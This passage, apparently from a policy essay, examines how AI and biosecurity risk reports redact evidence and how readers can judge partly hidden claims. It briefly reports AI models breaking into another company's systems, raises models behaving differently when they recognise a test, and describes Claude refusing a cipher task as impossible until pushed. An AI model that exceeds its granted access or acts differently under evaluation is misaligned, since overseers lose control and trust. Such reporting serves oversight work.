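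The contents page of Anthropic's broader risk report from the same month includes the entry "[Appendix redacted]". This is crude but useful, because readers know that something is missing and roughly where it was. They still can't know whether the company left out other material without marking it. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz praised the company's August 2026 report for revealing alarming facts that it did not have to disclose, but only on the assumption that Anthropic was not "silently omitting the worst of it".

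In an unusual check, Anthropic gave a copy of its Mythos 5 model access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked it whether the August draft of the company's risk report misrepresented, omitted or over-redacted what the company knew, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The check took 24 minutes, and the review opens by acknowledging the conflict of interest. Asking about over-redaction is a good idea, since security reviewers normally look only for text to remove. But a review by a company's own product is weak evidence of the company's candour, and outsiders would need the same access to repeat it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August lists "redaction scope and transparency" among the recent changes to the company's safety policy.

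### What the law allows developers to remove

State law now sets some of these rules. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on advanced AI, requires large developers to publish a framework on how they manage catastrophic risks. They may redact only what is necessary to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe the nature of each redaction and justify it, as far as the reason for secrecy permits, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

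The European Union's code of practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the EU AI Act, distinguishes more clearly between what the regulator and the public receive. Signatories give their full framework to the EU's AI Office. Where publication is needed to assess or reduce serious risks, they publish a summary, from which they can remove commercially sensitive information and anything that would weaken their safeguards. This gives the public less to read than California's approach, which also provides an explanation of what was left out, but it guarantees that a regulator can read the original.

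Both sets of rules would cover Anthropic's two reasons for redaction. Neither can do much about vague wording, which hides more than redaction does. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored the published frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria, drawn largely from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, with 34%, and the median was 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and most used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major decisions. A developer that sets no firm threshold has none to redact and makes few commitments it could violate. SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a developer violates its own framework, but Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation remains legally unclear.

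### Cautious reviewers and the DNA-screening study

Reviewers can also remove too much. Companies that make DNA to order check their customers and compare the requested sequences with known dangerous ones. An industry consortium worked with Microsoft to test whether these checks would recognise proteins redesigned by AI, and found gaps in some screening systems. The companies urgently needed to know about the gaps so they could repair them, but the same information could interest someone hoping to get past the checks.

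Microsoft and Twist Bioscience, a DNA manufacturer, discussed the risks at length before publishing their report on the pilot. James Diggans of Twist described the process at a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Disseminating In Silico and Computational Biological Research* (2025). He said reviewers' opinions varied widely and depended on their personal tolerance for risk. The most cautious reviewers tended to have outsized influence, because authors may keep removing information until every reviewer is satisfied.

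When every reviewer must be satisfied, a report can lose sentences that most of them consider harmless, even if each reviewer is sensible. Suppose ten reviewers each object to a different sentence, and the other nine see no harm in it. All ten sentences are cut, and adding reviewers can only shorten the text further. Lewis and colleagues would defend some of this caution, but in a report about a security gap, the deleted sentences may be the ones that help defenders close it.

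Such disagreements are hard to settle with evidence because, as Diggans pointed out, nobody can make the designed proteins in a laboratory to test whether they would work as weapons. He wanted a shared vocabulary for information hazards and more formal norms for deciding what to withhold, so that reviewers would have to justify their decisions by the category of hazard rather than by intuition.

Nick Sofroniew of EvolutionaryScale, which builds AI models of proteins, found instead that his company's outside experts agreed fairly easily, perhaps because it had asked them to concentrate on concrete, immediate risks and set aside imagined ones. That instruction probably helps, but it could also produce agreement by excluding the rare and terrible cases that justify the review. It would be safer to ask each reviewer to name who would benefit from a sentence and how much, and then ask the defenders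 what they would lose without it.

The fuller paper appeared in *Science* in October 2025. Researchers can apply for its withheld data and methods under Microsoft's tiered-access scheme. Such a scheme reduces the harm from withholding too much, because defenders who need a deleted passage can still get it.

### The reports side by side

| Report | What it ranks or measures | What the public does not see | Who can see it |
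|---|---|---|---|
| Academies' study of biological AI tools | Concern about the tools' capabilities, using the 2018 framework | Classified evidence, which the committee did not see either | Government agencies that hold such evidence |
| International AI Safety Report | AI performance compared with experts; share of tools open to misuse | Sensitive test results and classified data | Developers and governments, each holding a part |
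| Anthropic's system cards and risk reports | New models' results against the company's own thresholds | Text that would aid misuse or reveal commercial secrets | Technical staff and some outside reviewers |
| Microsoft and Twist study | How well DNA-order screening recognises AI-designed proteins | Hazardous data and methods | Approved applicants, in tiers |

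## Judging a report whose evidence is partly hidden

Careful readers have good reasons to distrust a report that withholds part of its evidence. Each of the four objections below has a partial answer and suggests a check that doesn't require publishing the hidden material.

### "Outsiders cannot test the claim"

In late 2024 this was a strong objection to most public claims about AI and biological weapons. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) reviewed the published studies of whether chatbots help people plan a biological attack. The earliest, from 2023, gave chatbots to three small groups of students and had no comparison group using only the internet. RAND tested 45 people and OpenAI tested 100, and neither found a statistically significant benefit over the internet alone. RAND did not specify which models it had used. Anthropic reported "minor uplift" from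 its Claude 3 model, but did not say how many people took part or what expertise they had.

Peppin and colleagues concluded that the evidence did not support the popular concern about AI and biological weapons. That conclusion is now dated, because AI systems without safeguards have since given substantial help on proxy tasks. Their complaint about unreported methods is still relevant, and it applies to reassuring results as much as to alarming ones. A reader cannot reproduce RAND's finding of no effect without knowing which model it tested, and the same problem affects Anthropic's finding of a small effect.

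Independent checks are rare in related research. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) examined ten papers on AI alignment, the problem of keeping an AI system's behaviour compatible with human values. None cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. One person classified the papers, and the sample is so small that the true share of papers citing such a check could be as high as 28%.

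*NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) offers the best reply to this objection. The paper proposes that NeurIPS, a leading AI research conference, allow stronger safety claims only when more people can examine the evidence.

| Tier | Who can examine the evidence | What the claim can support |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Anyone | Ordinary scientific conclusions |
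| Controlled | A confidential panel or approved auditors; the public gets a summary and the reasons for redactions | Strong but qualified conclusions |
| Restricted | Nobody outside the organisation | Background only, and never a conclusion that a model is below a danger threshold or fit for release |

For controlled claims, a panel of five to seven people would examine the evidence and publish a statement of 200 to 500 words. Vishwarupe and colleagues illustrate this with an invented company that says its model falls short of a danger threshold on 2,400 secret prompts. The panel accepts the claim but adds three caveats. The AI system that graded the answers disagreed with human graders on about 8% of a sample. The company had not tested the model with software that lets it act over many steps. Nobody had checked whether the model behaved differently because it recognised the test. Readers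 can then judge how far to trust the result without seeing the prompts.

The rule is hardest on claims about the gravest dangers. As an example of evidence too sensitive to show even to a panel, Vishwarupe and colleagues give a live test of how much a model helps with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. This strictness is right for reassuring claims, because a company that wants to release a model should carry the burden of proof. Warnings deserve more leniency, since acting on a false warning will usually do less damage than releasing a dangerous model on a false reassurance. OpenAI followed this logic when it turned on extra safeguards without definitive evidence that its models needed them.

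The proposal would also miss many safety claims, because it covers only conference papers and companies publish many of their claims in system cards. Its confidential panel would start with at most five papers per cycle. Vishwarupe and colleagues expect companies to cooperate because companies value the legitimacy of peer review, but that seems optimistic when a company can post its results online. Readers can still apply the same rule to a system card by checking whether a named outsider has examined the evidence and, if none has, treating a reassuring claim as background. To settle the objection for a particular claim, the outsider would have to rerun the test with the withheld material and report whether the result held.

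### "'Information hazard' is a convenient excuse"

A company can gain from secrecy even when publication would help no attacker. Anthropic acknowledges redacting its reports for commercial reasons as well as to prevent misuse, and fear of legal consequences can also lead companies to withhold information. At a workshop held for *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), 22 experts asked what protects an organisation that discloses a danger before anyone has fixed it. Without legal protection, they thought, organisations may have strong reasons to suppress information that would help others understand the risk.

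Navaie's answer is to make every decision to withhold something leave a public trace. Researchers would choose from a "disclosure ladder" with four levels:

- publish everything that the law permits;
- publish with the hazardous parts removed, and log the reason;
- share the sensitive material only with vetted outsiders;
- announce now that the material exists and why it is restricted, and release it once the risk has fallen.

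The ladder covers trade secrets as well as hazards, so readers can't infer the motive for a restriction from its level alone. The review committee is more likely to expose it. The committee includes at least the lead researcher, an independent safety reviewer and an outside expert in the subject, and it must complete a five-part form for each restriction. On the form, it states who could misuse the material and how, how likely and how serious the harm would be, whether a milder measure would work, which level of the ladder applies, and when it will reconsider. A missing answer is a reason to refuse the restriction. A purely commercial secret should fail on the first part, because nobody can name a plausible attacker who would use it.

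The committee then publishes a log entry with the level, the categories of material withheld, the date or condition for reconsidering, and the names of the members who signed. Anyone can challenge the restriction, including because it has continued past its date. At least half of the committee members who hear the challenge must be new.

This would catch researchers who withhold evidence without much thought more reliably than those determined to hide it. The lead researcher sits on the committee, a skilled writer can invent a threat model to justify withholding almost anything, and the public log needn't include the completed form. Still, outsiders can easily spot an overdue date, and a named signatory has a reputation to lose.

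Another approach is to let outsiders read everything and report on it. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes giving independent evaluators much the same access to a developer's systems, staff and documents as an employee has. In March 2026 a METR evaluator spent three weeks at Anthropic testing how it monitors its internal AI agents. That summer METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its models had broken into another company's systems, those of Hugging Face. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have since promised to host more such assessments.

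Charnock and colleagues compare four options for publishing the results: no announcement, a bare statement that the assessment took place, a summary, and a detailed report. The bare statement could mislead readers into taking the developer's participation as proof that its practices are sound. Charnock and colleagues recommend detailed reports at least every quarter. The developer could redact sensitive information but not findings that are merely unfavourable. The evaluators would control the text and state whether any redaction affects their conclusions.

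That last statement is probably the most useful sentence a partly hidden report can contain, because its author has read both versions and has no trade secrets to protect. Its value depends on the evaluators' independence and on terms that developers have not yet fully accepted. OpenAI kept the right to redact any non-public information except an agreed description of the engagement's scope and terms. In a broader METR report that drew on the Anthropic visit, some supporting context was removed without a mark at each omission. Charnock and colleagues also discuss an exit clause that would let a developer block the findings, leaving the public with only the assessment's purpose and dates. Readers should therefore find out who had the final say over the text before relying on an assessment.

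A cryptographic hash can provide a narrower assurance, that nobody has altered the withheld material since publication. A hash function is a public calculation that turns a file of any length into a short string of characters, called a hash. The same file always produces the same hash, and changing one comma produces a completely different one. With a good hash function, nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file that matches. Suppose the developer of Larch, the invented model from earlier, keeps its 100 questions private but prints their hash in the public report. A year later it gives the questions to an auditor, who repeats the calculation. If the two hashes match, the auditor has exactly the file that the developer had when it published the report.

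A match does not show that the questions were good, that the developer reported the scores honestly or that it had a sound reason for secrecy. The developer might have written four sets of questions and published the fingerprint of the most flattering one. A fingerprint can also leak a short secret. If a school published the fingerprint of the room number where it keeps the answer key, a pupil could calculate the fingerprint of every room number and see which one matched. To prevent this, the school should add a long random string to the room number before calculating the fingerprint, and keep the string secret until it reveals the room number.

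Navaie recommends publishing fingerprints of released files so that auditors can detect later changes, conducting random audits, and using a lottery to select claims for independent checking. Navaie concedes that a well-funded organisation could still produce convincing paperwork without any substance.

### "A vague warning causes confusion"

Events in the first week of December 2026 support this objection. On 30 November, Anthropic published research on lattices, the mathematics behind new encryption standards designed to withstand future quantum computers. Outside cryptographers judged the work interesting but no threat to encryption in use. Two days later, the US government issued a warning about something else, without making clear that its subject was different.

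On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA) and two other US cybersecurity offices announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that the agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat" and did not identify the affected systems. The NSA separately told operators of the government's most sensitive networks to speed up their move to post-quantum encryption, and listed several methods to find and remove. It did not say that anyone had broken those methods, and Matishak and Martin could not tell whether the warning referred to Anthropic's lattice research.

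The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets civilian encryption standards, responded late on 3 December. It expressed confidence in its post-quantum standards, told organisations to adopt them faster and promised a tighter timetable for retiring older methods. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) reports that NIST named no algorithms and did not seem to address the private discoveries.

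People with partial information drew different conclusions. The chief executive of Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company briefed by the government, advised assuming that both main types of older web encryption were affected. A former NSA official thought people were reading too much into the announcements. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used encryption library, compared the methods the NSA had flagged with those it still tolerated, and inferred which type the hidden discovery might concern. SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026) reached a similar conclusion, but added that the NSA has to protect some secrets for 75 years or more, so its concerns probably differ from an ordinary reader's.

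Soghoian, writing on 4 December, feared that panic would lead to a rushed replacement of encryption across the economy, without the years of planning and testing that preceded the year 2000 computer changeover. He also asked whether the NSA had already known of the weaknesses and kept them secret to exploit them. He had no evidence of this, but argued that people outside the intelligence agencies should have a say in such decisions.

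On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the encryption that protects the internet. The findings did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and were unrelated to the lattice papers. The companies withheld their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries, and restricted access to the findings. They cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who had argued that week that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. That is a good reason to continue the research, but it doesn't settle how much to publish. If adversaries are likely to find the same weaknesses, defenders need a clear warning sooner.

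The agencies could have avoided much of the confusion by telling readers on 2 December that the discoveries were unrelated to the lattice papers. This would have told attackers little that they could not already infer from the NSA's list. Writers of a warning can withhold the method and still state what is safe, who needs to act and by when. They can test a draft by asking several outsiders what they would do after reading it. If the answers conflict, the draft needs more information about the decision, which the writers can add without giving more detail about the weakness.

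Anthropic had handled two earlier cryptographic findings very differently, publishing full papers on both on 28 July, with demonstration code for one. The more serious attack was on HAWK, a proposed post-quantum digital signature method, and cut the computation needed to break its smallest version by a factor of about 67 million. Anthropic had told HAWK's designers in June, given government and industry advance copies, and timed its release to coincide with a notice on NIST's public mailing list, after which anyone with the skill could check the result.

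Anthropic could publish both attacks in full because nobody was using HAWK to protect anything, and the other attack worked only on a deliberately weakened version of a common cipher. Full publication didn't prevent confusion either. *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* (2026), a commentary from the day of the release, calls the press coverage "predictably bad in both directions". But experts could resolve a dispute by reading the papers, whereas in December they had to guess at the discoveries from which methods the NSA had told operators to remove. Anthropic wrote in July that researchers should work out with government and industry how to handle a flaw that had immediate real-world effects, and the December announcements suggest that they had not finished doing so.

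### "An AI system can fill in the gaps"

In 2012 some flu experts objected to redacting the H5N1 papers because knowledgeable scientists could work out the missing parts. Capable AI systems could make that kind of expertise much easier to obtain. Researchers could test this directly by giving an AI system the public version of a report and counting how many of the withheld details it recovers. There seem to be no published results from such a test in any field.

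The closest evidence is the attack on HAWK. Mathematicians had proved that a kind of hidden symmetry would permit an attack if someone could find it efficiently, but nobody knew whether that was possible. The public therefore had an outline of the attack without its central piece. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found that piece and verified the attack in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000. The person supervising it was not an expert in that branch of cryptography, and human reviewers had missed the attack in two years of examining HAWK. A separate team used another AI model, GPT-5.6, to attack HAWK by a different mathematical route.

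In December, too, two companies had found weaknesses separately. Withholding such a discovery may therefore only give defenders time until someone else with a similar model makes it. That time is still valuable if they use it. Anthropic and OpenAI, for example, plan to finish moving their systems to post-quantum encryption in the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now.

Even a warning with no technical detail may help an AI system search for a weakness. When Anthropic first asked Claude to improve on known attacks against the common cipher, Claude would not work on the problem because it judged an improvement impossible. It succeeded after a researcher repeatedly told it to keep looking for something new. An official announcement that a weakness exists could encourage a system in the same way, with more authority. Redaction does not remove this risk, which is called an attention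 hazard.

These results do not apply directly to biology, where guesses are usually harder to check. A computer can check many mathematical guesses quickly, and Anthropic could confirm the HAWK attack by running it. Claude found the attack on the weakened cipher in a week, but two researchers needed nearly a month to be confident that it was correct. In biology, an AI system's guess at a missing step could look complete and still be wrong, so it must usually be tested in a laboratory. Peppin and colleagues point out that this takes equipment, materials and specialised skill. This protection will weaken as AI systems improve at working out why experiments fail, which they already do better than most specialists on one virology test.

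Before publishing a redacted report, developers could give the draft to their strongest model, with its safeguards off, and ask it to reconstruct the withheld details. Reviewers who have the full version would then count how many it recovered. Developers would need to publish only the total, such as "2 of 12 withheld items". They would have to keep the transcripts private and repeat the test with each stronger model, which might recover details that earlier models could not.

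Such a test might also show which parts of a risk analysis are safest to publish. Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop supported sharing general findings widely and detailed scenarios only with trusted bodies. They also suggested that a risk model's structure, meaning the steps that lead to harm and how they connect, may often be more useful to share than the numbers attached to each step, which may be more sensitive. Capable AI systems weaken the case for publishing that structure, because they might complete an outline that gives the steps without the numbers.
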